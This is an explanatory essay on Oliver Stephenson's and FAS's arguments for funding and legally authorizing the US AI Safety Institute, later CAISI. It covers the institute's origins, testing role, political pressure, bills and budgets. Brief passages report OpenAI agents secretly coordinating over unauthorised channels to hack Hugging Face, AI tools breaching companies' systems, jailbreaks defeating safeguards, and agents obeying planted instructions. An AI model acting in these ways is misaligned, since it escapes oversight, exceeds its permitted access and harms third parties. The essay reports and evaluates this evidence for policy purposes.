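# Oliver Stephenson's Case for Funding and Empowering the US AI Safety Institute

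## The AI Safety Institute and Stephenson's work at FAS

Oliver Stephenson was Associate Director for AI and Emerging Technology Policy at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy organisation in Washington. In the FAS work listed under his name, he argues that the US government should be able to test AI systems itself, and that it should build on the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a small body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a changed mission.

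NIST is the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It has little power to compel anyone, so companies and other agencies mostly adopt its guidelines because they find them useful or because a contract or regulator cites them. Its scientists had studied machine learning and natural language processing for decades before ChatGPT made the subject a national priority in late 2022, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* puts the agency's whole budget at about $1–1.3 billion a year, which has to cover much more than AI.

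Congress assigned some of NIST's AI work by statute. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, it directed the agency to support technical standards for trustworthy AI and for detecting bias in training data. NIST still lists these duties, which belong to the agency as a whole. The institute was created separately three years later.

### What the executive order asked of NIST

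President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It must stay within existing law, it provides no funding, and a later president can withdraw it with a signature.

Section 4.1 contains NIST's main tasks, with a deadline of 270 days, which fell in late July 2024. The agency had to:

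- write a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework (a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI) to cover generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content
- write a similar companion to its guide on secure software development
- start work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, above all those that could cause harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
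- set guidelines for red-teaming, meaning structured attempts to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system
- help to make testbeds available, together with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation.

The red-teaming guidelines mattered most for what the order calls "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that are good, or could easily be made good, at tasks that pose a serious security risk. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

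In Section 4.2, Biden used the Defense Production Act to require companies developing such models to report to the government on their training plans, security measures and the results of red-teaming based on NIST's guidance. Until Commerce set its own technical threshold, this applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Before NIST's guidance existed, companies still had to report any red-teaming they had done on a list of dangers, including biological weapons, software exploits and a model's ability to replicate itself.

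NIST also received some smaller jobs. It was to work with industry on how to screen orders for synthetic DNA, write guidelines on a privacy technique called differential privacy, and develop tools to help federal agencies manage the risks of their own AI.

Almost all of this is guidance. Biden told NIST to explain how to test AI, and he told companies to hand over the results of tests they ran themselves. The order did not tell NIST to test any company's model. Biden assigned the government's own evaluations to other departments. The Secretary of Energy was to build tools for detecting nuclear, chemical and biological threats in AI outputs, and the Secretary of Homeland Security was to assess whether AI could help someone produce such weapons. The order therefore did not give NIST the capacity that Stephenson wants to strengthen there.

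The order also did not give NIST any funds. Section 13(b), in the full text on GovInfo, makes everything in the order "subject to the availability of appropriations". The phrase is standard in executive orders, but it has consequences for an agency of NIST's size.

### How the institute came about

The order does not mention an AI Safety Institute. It creates a White House AI Council and instructs the Department of Homeland Security to set up an "Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board". The board's name is confusingly similar to the institute's, but it is an advisory committee with no connection to NIST.

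Two days later, on 1 November 2023, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in a press release, *At the Direction of President Biden ...* (2023), that it would establish the institute through NIST to support the department's responsibilities under the order. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain for the AI Safety Summit at the time. Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023) similarly described the institute as part of the department's updated role.

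The institute came from a decision by the Commerce Department. Biden may well have asked for it, as the title of the department's announcement indicates, but the request is not in his executive order, and Congress passed no law on the matter. Later accounts often blur this. Government Technology, for example, reported in February 2024 that the order had required NIST to establish the institute.

The department's first list of tasks for the institute included the expected work on safety and testing standards, on authenticating AI-generated content and on test environments for researchers. The department also went beyond the order by putting the institute in charge of the government's efforts on "evaluating the most advanced AI models", which is much closer to what Stephenson has in mind.

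In early 2024 Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, an economic policy adviser to Biden, as director and Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, as chief technology officer. Kelly said in NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* that the tasks in the order came first, though she also hoped to build "a long-term asset for the country and the world". In April Raimondo added five more people, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion ...*. The best known in AI safety circles was Paul Christiano, a researcher on aligning AI with human intentions, who became head of AI safety.

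Raimondo released the institute's strategy in May 2024, as the AI Seoul Summit began. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* summarises the strategy and the problems it identifies, including a lack of standard metrics for frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) and immature testing methods. The institute planned to test advanced models itself, write guidelines and do research. It had also opened an office in the San Francisco area, partly to recruit, and Raimondo announced a network linking it with its counterparts abroad.

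Testing was still voluntary for the companies. That August the institute signed agreements with two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, on research, testing and evaluation, as NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. President Biden did not instruct the institute to run tests until October 2024, in a national security memorandum that the 2023 order had called for. According to *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, Biden made the institute the government's main contact with private developers for voluntary testing before and after a model's release, and told it to test at least two frontier models within 180 days.

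### The consortium that FAS joined

FAS's involvement began with the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which Raimondo announced on 8 February 2024. More than 200 organisations joined initially, including AI companies, universities, civil society groups and state and local governments. NIST described their job as contributing to the order's priorities: guidelines for red-teaming, evaluating capabilities, managing risk and watermarking synthetic content. By the order's first anniversary, the U.S. Department of Commerce counted about 280 members.

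The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) announced its own membership the same day in *FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium* (2024). In the announcement, its chief executive, Dan Correa, said that rigorous analysis of AI's effects was essential to public trust. Divyansh Kaushik, then its Associate Director for Emerging Technologies and National Security, said that FAS would work with other members on measuring AI safety. They offered FAS's expertise but did not ask Congress to fund the institute or put it into law.

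FAS later argued for strengthening a body whose consortium it had joined. The consortium had hundreds of other members, many of them large companies, so FAS's interest was fairly small, but readers of the later documents should know about it.

### Authorization and appropriation

Much of the argument about the institute concerns authorization and appropriation, two things Congress can do for a federal body. An authorization is a law that establishes a body or programme and defines its duties, but does not by itself provide money. An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum, usually for a single fiscal year.

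A government body can have funding without formal authorization, as the institute did. The Center for AI Policy put the institute's funding at $10 million and noted that Congress had never formally authorized it. NIST could spend the money and hire people, but no statute defined the institute's purpose or required the Commerce Department to keep it.

That left the institute vulnerable when the administration changed. Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, according to a US Code note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The revocation did not close the institute, since the order had not created it, but it removed the tasks that Kelly had called the first priority. NIST's duties under the 2020 act stayed in force. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI innovation and trustworthiness*, published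 after Trump took office, described the institute as existing "on a temporary basis" and urged the new administration to work with Congress to continue its technical work.

### Stephenson's career

Stephenson studied earthquakes before he moved into AI policy. He has degrees in physics from Cambridge and a doctorate in geophysics from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he worked on using deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, in disaster response. According to Caltech, he helped develop a method for mapping collapsed buildings after a disaster in a 2019 class that brought scientists together with AI experts. The American Geosciences Institute reports in *Oliver Stephenson Named 2022-2023 AGI Fisher Congressional Fellow* that NASA was incorporating this research into its disaster response products by the time he left for Washington.

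The fellowship in that title placed him in Senator Markey's office on Capitol Hill for a year, according to a list of past fellows in the American Geosciences Institute's *Fellowship Opportunity*. His work in Congress covered AI, national security, civil rights and the environment. He then moved to FAS, where he was Associate Director by early 2025. The *FAS Statement on Generative AI Use* lists him and a colleague, Clara Langevin, as contacts for journalists. His FAS profile page, *Oliver Stephenson*, now calls him its former Associate Director.

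He has therefore built a machine learning system for practical use, which many people in AI policy have not done. But finding damaged buildings in satellite data is very different from testing frontier models, so his case for the institute has to rest on its arguments.

### Which documents are his

FAS has published a good deal on the institute and on NIST, but not all of it is Stephenson's work. His profile lists seven works, dated from 24 March 2025 to 11 June 2026. Three concern the government's capacity to test AI, and the other four deal with face recognition, global security, and trust and fairness in AI. The table shows those three alongside two earlier FAS documents that are not listed under his name.

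| Date | FAS document | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2024 | *FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium* | FAS as an institution, quoting Correa and Kaushik |
| June 2024 | *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* | No author named; not listed under Stephenson |
| 24 March 2025 | *Securing American AI Leadership* | Listed under Stephenson; a public comment by FAS |
| 28 July 2025 | *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* | Listed under Stephenson |
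| 5 February 2026 | *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* | Listed under Stephenson |

A listing does not show that he wrote a document alone, and the March 2025 comment in particular is best read as FAS's position, with Stephenson as the staff member attached to it. Stephenson (2025) wrote on the social network Bluesky in July 2025 that "we at the Federation of American Scientists" had offered ideas for the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI policy plan, but he introduced his comments on the finished plan as "my take". The July blog post is therefore probably the closest of the three to a personal statement.

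The NIST Foundation memo, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), is the most likely source of confusion because it makes a related case. It proposes that Congress charter a nonprofit to raise private and philanthropic money for NIST's work. The memo came out of a 2024 project in which FAS collected 15 legislative ideas from experts in various fields, as Dutta (2024) describes in *Policy memo published for the FAS AI Legislation Policy Sprint*. The AI safety memos that FAS published in 2025 are not Stephenson's either. Fellows wrote them during a six-month, part-time fellowship that FAS ran with the Aspen Institute.

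Web searches under Stephenson's name turn up no signed article, interview or quotation about the institute from before March 2025, though a remark to a reporter could still be in a newspaper archive. The one earlier quotation they turn up is from February 2025 and concerns DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose model had just startled Washington. In *How DeepSeek is looming over Paris AI* (2025), he said that it had captured public attention like nothing since perhaps ChatGPT, and that policymakers were responding. His traceable record on the institute begins the following month, when FAS had to make its case to the administration that had revoked Biden's order.

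## Why the government should test AI itself

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public to suggest ideas for its AI Action Plan. The Federation of American Scientists responded in March with *Securing American AI Leadership*, the comment listed under Stephenson's name. It made 22 recommendations under four pillars: unleashing innovation, speeding up adoption across the economy, making AI secure and trustworthy, and strengthening the government's existing AI institutions and programmes.

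The institute comes under the pillar on existing institutions, alongside a public inventory of the federal government's own uses of AI and a pilot scheme that gives academics computing power. FAS urged the administration to "Support the NIST AI Safety Institute" and gave its reasons in one six-sentence paragraph. It did not specify an amount of funding or ask for new legal powers. Unlike most of the other recommendations, this one does not link to a longer memo.

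The passage is closer to an endorsement than an argument, and a reader has to find most of the reasoning elsewhere in the comment. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI is entering sectors where mistakes are costly, such as national security, healthcare and finance.
2. AI systems fail in ways that are hard to predict, and dangerous abilities can appear without warning during development or after release.
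3. Rigorous tests and shared standards reduce these risks.
4. People trust AI more when they know that someone has tested it properly.
5. Trust speeds up adoption at home and makes foreign customers readier to use American models.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) was writing for an administration that wanted growth and had just revoked Biden's order, so it presented safety mostly as a way to increase AI adoption. Stephenson made a similar argument in his July 2025 blog post on the finished plan. In the summary on his FAS profile, he warns that low public trust could hold back innovation and adoption, and that failing to uphold high standards would leave the country at a disadvantage against its competitors.

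None of this explains why the *government* should do the testing. A hospital that wants a reliable diagnostic model cares that someone competent has tested it, but may not care who did it.

### What the Commerce Department needs to know

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had a better answer by February 2026, in its memo *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. The memo mainly proposes a new laboratory, but it starts from the work that the Commerce Department already has to do. Nearly two fifths of the Action Plan's recommendations involve the department, and FAS identified four areas in which the department needs to understand AI models in depth.

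Government testing would help develop the basic science of evaluating AI. Companies want to know that a medical assistant will not give harmful advice, or that an AI agent (a system that acts on a user's behalf) will not misspend money, and current methods cannot predict this well. FAS also thinks the United States cannot credibly lead on international standards without trusted ways to evaluate AI. The Commerce Department has to find security problems in foreign and domestic models, such as hidden back doors, leaks of sensitive data and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). It also runs export controls, so its officials need to know what models and chips can do when deciding which to restrict.

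The export control argument is the most persuasive of these. When the government decides whether to restrict exports of chips and models, it should not rely only on information from the companies that sell them. This argument holds even if testing doesn't make the public trust AI. A similar argument applies to federal purchasing, since FAS wanted the evaluations to inform the government's own buying rules.

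The Trump administration had already accepted much of this in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It asked CAISI to work with developers to evaluate their frontier models for national security risks, and to look for back doors in foreign models. It also called for guidelines that federal agencies could use to run their own tests, and for investment in testbeds and the science of measuring AI. NIST counts seventeen tasks for CAISI under the plan.

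The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) compared the planned evaluation system to the Food and Drug Administration's drug approvals. That comparison seems too generous, because the FDA can keep a drug off the market, whereas CAISI has no power to hold back a model.

### Can tests catch the failures that matter?

The claim that AI fails unpredictably has held up well. In autumn 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* pointed to an incident in which hundreds of isolated OpenAI agents had used unauthorised message boards to coordinate a large-scale hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

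This is much stronger evidence than anything FAS could offer in March 2025. It is also awkward for people who trust testing, because OpenAI has one of the most experienced evaluation teams in the world and evidently did not anticipate what happened.

A test can show that a model is able to do something, but failing the test is much weaker evidence that the model is unable to do it. The testers may have used the wrong prompts or spent too little time, or the model may behave differently once it has real tools and other agents to work with. In *AI is sprinting past human control* (2026), the Atlantic Council said that frontier AI exposes the limits of today's testing systems.

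NIST is still working out some of the basics of testing AI. On 24 November 2026 it published a draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. "SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI, and uplift is how much more someone can do with a model than without it. Uplift is central to judging whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build, so it matters that NIST is only now consulting on how to measure it. In July NIST had also unveiled a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). Unpublished test data should help with the common problem that models may have been trained on the questions.

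In its 2026 memo, FAS called predicting models' performance an extremely challenging technical problem and treated that as a reason to invest in research. This is reasonable, but the difficulty is a weaker argument for the government endorsing models. If the tests are unreliable, an endorsement could make people trust a model more than they should.

Testing a system also doesn't ensure that people use it well. NIST has run public tests of face recognition software since 2000, probably the closest precedent for what the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wants. Yet in a May 2026 report listed under Stephenson's name, FAS counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition errors, and blamed people as much as the software. Better tests would not have stopped a police officer from treating a weak match as proof.

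### From testing to trust, and from trust to adoption

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that testing builds trust. FAS cited no study that measures this effect. New America, a think tank, made a similar case in its own comments on the Action Plan, quoting researchers who point out that we trust bridges, medicines and food because of rigorous assessment. The analogy has some force, but in all of those fields an inspector can close the bridge or withdraw the product, so people may trust the enforcement as much as the test.

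Surveys offer some support. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, most people said they would be more willing to trust AI if it came with assurances such as independent checks. But in practice, consumers did not wait for a government evaluation before using AI. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 100 million less than a week after Raimondo announced the institute in November 2023, before the institute had tested anything.

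Trust may matter more to hospitals, banks and foreign governments, which have lawyers and purchasing rules and often need evidence that a product is safe. Stephenson's case depends most on this version of the claim, which is plausible, but direct evidence for it is hard to find. The argument about exports is also harder to make because foreign buyers may not regard the US government as a neutral judge of American models, particularly when the same department promotes their export.

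Good testing should also sometimes reduce trust. If a model is unsafe, a competent tester will say so and fewer people will use it. This benefits the public, though an administration that mainly wants adoption may not welcome it.

Government testing can do little for public confidence unless people see the results. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, compares AI testing with car safety testing, where a federal agency crashes cars with dummies inside into walls and shares the data with the public. A secret test could still help officials with export controls or warn a company about a flaw.

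### Why not leave it to companies and auditors?

AI companies already test their own models. They have full access, far more computing power than NIST, and staff who know how the systems work. Where a company has a conflict of interest, it could hire an outside auditor.

FAS only briefly addressed why the government should test AI itself. In the 2026 memo, it accepted that company laboratories address some of the same questions, but replied that the government needs its own experts who can act in the public interest. However, the Center for Strategic and International Studies noted in *Toward Reliable AI, from the Bottom Up* that public organisations pursue parochial interests just as private ones do, and suggested that universities and other parts of civil society should help build the benchmarks.

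The case for some government testing capacity is much better than the case for a government monopoly, which is weak and which FAS did not ask for. Some tests, such as checking whether a model could leak nuclear secrets, need classified information, so most private auditors could not run them. An auditor whom a company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient, and officials without technical knowledge would struggle to notice if it was.

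OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. This suggests that at least one large developer sees value in government testing. OpenAI may also have asked because it prefers voluntary testing to regulation.

### What voluntary access has produced

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published the first result, a report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers used publicly available jailbreaks and, in most cases, got past the built-in safeguards they tested.

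That finding is useful, and it came from people with no stake in selling the model. But Anthropic had already released the model in October, and the institute could not have stopped it. When testing is voluntary, the companies also decide how much testers see. A fellow's 2025 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, explains that some evaluations require a model's full weights (its parameters). For those, the government would have to host the model on machines secure enough to keep a foreign state from stealing it. Without such a facility, the fellow warned, testers would be severely limited in what they could evaluate.

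The centre published its best-known evaluation on 30 September 2025. It could test DeepSeek's models without asking because the company releases their weights. The centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks covering general ability, cyber skills, security and other subjects. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The testers also planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to process. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on American frontier models.

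This comparison is good evidence that a small public team can do serious work. A company considering building a product on DeepSeek could act on the results, and would have reason to doubt them if OpenAI had published them. However, the centre was free to choose its target here. The argument from trust also requires candid public reports about American models, and access to those models depends on the companies' goodwill.

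### Political pressure

A tester inside the government is exposed to political pressure from whoever runs it. The *2025 AI Action Plan* contains some signs of this. The administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, and asked CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Those talking points may be legitimate to measure, but the choice of topic is hardly neutral. The DeepSeek evaluation included such a test, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the overall results as proof that American AI dominates.

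In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics quoted in the ABC News story feared that the centre might alter or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could make the centre more prominent.

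The centre seems to have stopped reporting publicly on the leading American models, but it still publishes guidance and writes about Chinese models. NIST's list of publications includes an item on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 14 August 2026, and guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation. The Associated Press was therefore putting it a little too strongly when it described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

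This greatly weakens the argument from trust. It weakens the argument that officials need to understand AI much less, because the government can learn from a test it keeps secret. Stephenson's case in March 2025 rested mainly on trust, and FAS did not ask for protection of the institute's independence or its right to publish.

### The centre's testing role in late 2026

By November 2026 the US AI Safety Institute had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. Testing before release remains voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports that the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind,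 Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had renegotiated its earlier ones.

But Trump gave the most sensitive new work to other agencies. His Executive Order 14409 set up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities, which a fellow at the Federation of American Scientists examined in its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop the benchmarks, and only have to consult NIST. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The scheme is voluntary, and the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to a covered model before they release it to selected partners.

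The fellow objected mainly that the NSA both helps set the standard and judges who meets it, with no outside check. The Federation of American Scientists memo therefore proposes that independent, federally funded laboratories do the technical assessment while the NSA keeps the final decision.

The administration settled the details of its voluntary hacking tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). More than a month later, the White House had still not released the testing framework, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

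On 29 September, Trump and six leading companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that relies heavily on the companies to police themselves. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, a new White House task force is to put the accord into practice and may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

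This is close to the private alternative that FAS discussed only briefly. An industry body or outside auditors could do much of the routine testing, and they may well get better access than CAISI does. The government would still need people who can tell a careful audit from a lenient one.

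## Legal footing and money from Congress

Commerce Secretary Raimondo created the institute by announcement, and supporters worried that a later secretary could close it the same way. The Center for AI Policy argued in late 2024 that the Commerce Department could change the institute's scope or eliminate it on its own, and that the institute needed a law from Congress to be stable.

A statute would set out the institute's duties, and the Commerce Department could not lawfully drop them without going back to Congress. It should also make funding easier to get, because the committees that write spending bills have more reason to fund a body Congress has already approved. The National Taxpayers Union usually campaigns for lower spending, but its *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* makes a similar argument. The group wants Congress to renew the 2020 AI act so that federal AI work has lasting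 reporting duties and funding authority, and doesn't swing with each change of policy.

### FAS's letter and the bills of 2024

On 29 July 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (2024) announced that it had joined 50 groups in a letter asking the Senate Commerce Committee to authorize the institute. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, also backed the letter. It went to the senior Democrats and Republicans on the Senate Commerce and House Science committees. The announcement does not name Stephenson.

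The letter is mostly about business. Many companies had held back from using AI for fear that something would go wrong, and the signatories thought voluntary standards would reassure them. A statute would guarantee companies of all sizes a continuing say in those standards. FAS added that the institute would be especially useful to firms outside the technology industry, which can't afford to develop their own tests. FAS made much the same argument about trust and adoption to the Trump administration eight months later.

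Congress had two bills before it. In *How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?*, Tsalidis and Klein (2024) of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute compared them line by line.

| | S. 4178, Future of AI Innovation Act | H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the body | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Mission | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary practices for assessing AI | Advance the science of measuring AI's reliability, security and safety, and develop voluntary practices and standards |
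| Testing | Assess AI systems, support red-teaming, coordinate testbeds with allies | Conduct evaluations, including by red-teaming |
| Other work | Tools against attacks on AI systems; detecting AI-generated content | Help federal agencies reduce AI risks; assess risks to the economy and national security |
| Deadline | 90 days after the law passes | None |
| Reports to Congress | On a related testbed programme only | On the centre's budget and goals, from 2026 |

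Tsalidis and Klein liked parts of each bill but thought both relied too much on voluntary cooperation. They also wanted the new body to test models directly, and noted that the bills often called for it to "support" or "coordinate" testing instead.

Both bills cleared their committees. A second coalition, with more than 60 members, then asked Congress to pass a law before the end of the year. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, the group's president, Brad Carson, called authorization "an easy, bipartisan step forward". Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

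The March 2025 comment listed under Stephenson's name adds very little to this argument. In it, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) said that bipartisan bills to codify the institute had advanced in Congress and cited this as evidence of "broad support", but it did not ask the White House to back a new bill. It did ask the White House to support legislation for the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing power, and for a NIST Foundation. FAS may have judged that an administration that had just revoked Biden's order would not campaign to make one of his creations permanent. The case for a statute comes mainly from FAS's 2024 letter and from other groups.

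### Redirected but not closed

Some advocates said in 2024 that the institute would end if a new president repealed the executive order. The institute survived even though Trump revoked the order in his first week and then, as Brookings reported, told officials to review every action taken under it so that they could suspend or rescind anything that stood in the way of American "global AI dominance".

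On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick ...* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security".

Lutnick kept more of the old work than this language suggests. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers, write guidelines and test models for dangerous abilities, though he told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. He also gave it the new jobs of assessing how far foreign AI had spread, looking for back doors in adversaries' systems, and representing American interests against "burdensome" regulation abroad.

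The institute outlived Biden's order, contrary to the strong version of the premise. The weaker version held up well, because a secretary changed the institute's name, priorities and diplomatic role by press release, without a vote in Congress.

It is less clear how much a statute would have prevented. If S. 4178 had passed, Lutnick could not have dropped the name "AI Safety Institute" or ignored the listed functions. But he could still have chosen which risks the staff worked on first, and most of the tasks he added would have been compatible with the old ones.

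### The bills of 2026

Senator Todd Young, a Republican, reintroduced the Senate bill on 26 February 2026 with another Republican and two Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3952, uses the name that Lutnick chose and almost the same mission as S. 4178. It gives the centre seventeen functions, which include:

- assessing AI systems, using information that is public or that companies volunteer
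- supporting red-teaming and finding out whether existing tests work
- helping other federal agencies to run their own evaluations
- examining safeguards against the use of AI to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons
- keeping a list, with the Labor Department, of occupations that should have priority for AI training.

The bill would also require NIST and the Energy Department to run a joint testbed programme, in which developers could volunteer their models for testing. The programme would end after seven years. The section establishing the centre does not authorize a specific sum.

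S. 3952 would not solve the problem of political pressure. Under the bill, the NIST director "may" publish aggregated and anonymised information as he or she considers appropriate, and none of the centre's functions requires it to publish its findings about a given model. The administration could therefore have stopped the centre's public reports on leading models in June 2026 even if the bill had been law. Another clause, which limits access to a company's confidential material to the company and the centre, might have had more effect. It would make it harder for White House staff to see that material informally, but it would also hinder legitimate sharing with, say, the National Security Agency.

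In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a much larger draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, dated 2 June 2026. FedScoop reported that it would authorize $100 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2029. The draft would also override many state AI laws, which makes it much harder to pass than a bill about a testing centre.

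Obernolte also introduced a separate bill for the centre. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026. Members added three topics to the centre's work under the bill: standards for AI agents, explaining how models reach their outputs, and how far AI is starting to do AI research by itself.

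The committee did not settle how much money the centre should get. Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Roll Call reported that he told colleagues nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he fully supported a higher figure (Babin, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*), but he did not want the sum to endanger the bill's later progress.

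The unanimous vote is good evidence that the centre has support in both parties. But it advanced H.R. 9363 only as far as H.R. 9497 got in 2024.

### The money, year by year

Congress funds NIST through a few large accounts and sets out in an explanatory statement how the agency should divide the money, including the institute's share. Under the fiscal 2026 spending act, the statement has the same effect on the allocation of funds as one agreed to by negotiators from both chambers (Congressional Record, 2026).

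In each of the first three years, the statement allowed NIST to spend "up to" $10 million on the institute, so NIST could have spent less. The table gives the sums by fiscal year, which runs from October to September.

| Fiscal year | The president's request | What Congress did for NIST | The institute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | Cut the whole agency's budget by more than 10% | Up to $10 million |
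| 2025 | $47.7 million extra for NIST's AI research, standards and testing | Extended the 2024 arrangement for the full year | Up to $10 million |
| 2026 | $831.9 million for all of NIST | Provided $1,847.1 million, with at least $55 million for AI | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 | $854.0 million for all of NIST | House committee proposed $1,299.8 million | $28.0 million requested |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from a coalition letter of 15 May 2025, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). FAS and Anthropic both signed it. The signatories asked senators to provide the extra $47.7 million that NIST had requested under Biden. This request is much more definite than the one in the March comment, but the money was for NIST's AI work in general, and the institute would have received only part of it.

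NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gives the total request for 2026, and Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the wording on AI. Congress more than doubled what Trump had asked for, but $663.2 million of the total was for projects that members of Congress had picked themselves, according to Gates and Szakal's slides in *NIST Budget Update* (2026). Funding for NIST's own laboratories fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

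The latest request is the first sign of a real increase. Gates and Szakal, who work on NIST's budget and planning, wrote in June 2026 that the centre would grow from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. They do not explain why the starting figure is slightly above the $10 million ceiling. The House Appropriations Committee had already reported its spending bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), on 15 May.

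The largest funding increase anyone in government had formally requested for the centre came from Trump, whose officials had spent the previous year distancing it from the word "safety". The new mission may have made the centre easier for Republicans to fund. If so, the flexibility that worried advocates of a statute has also helped the centre survive.

### How an authorized body can go short

If Congress had passed H.R. 9363 as the committee approved it, the centre would have a permanent place in law and an authorization of $20 million for fiscal 2027. The money would still have to come from the annual spending bill, which a different committee writes and which can legally provide less than the authorized amount. If that committee repeated the old ceiling of $10 million each year, the centre would receive at most half of its authorized budget, or $60 million of the $120 million over the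 six years that the bill covers.

A low authorization can also limit a body's funding. The administration requested $28 million, $8 million more than H.R. 9363 would authorize. Congress often appropriates more than it has authorized, but doing so would give opponents of the spending an easy objection. Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would have removed this problem.

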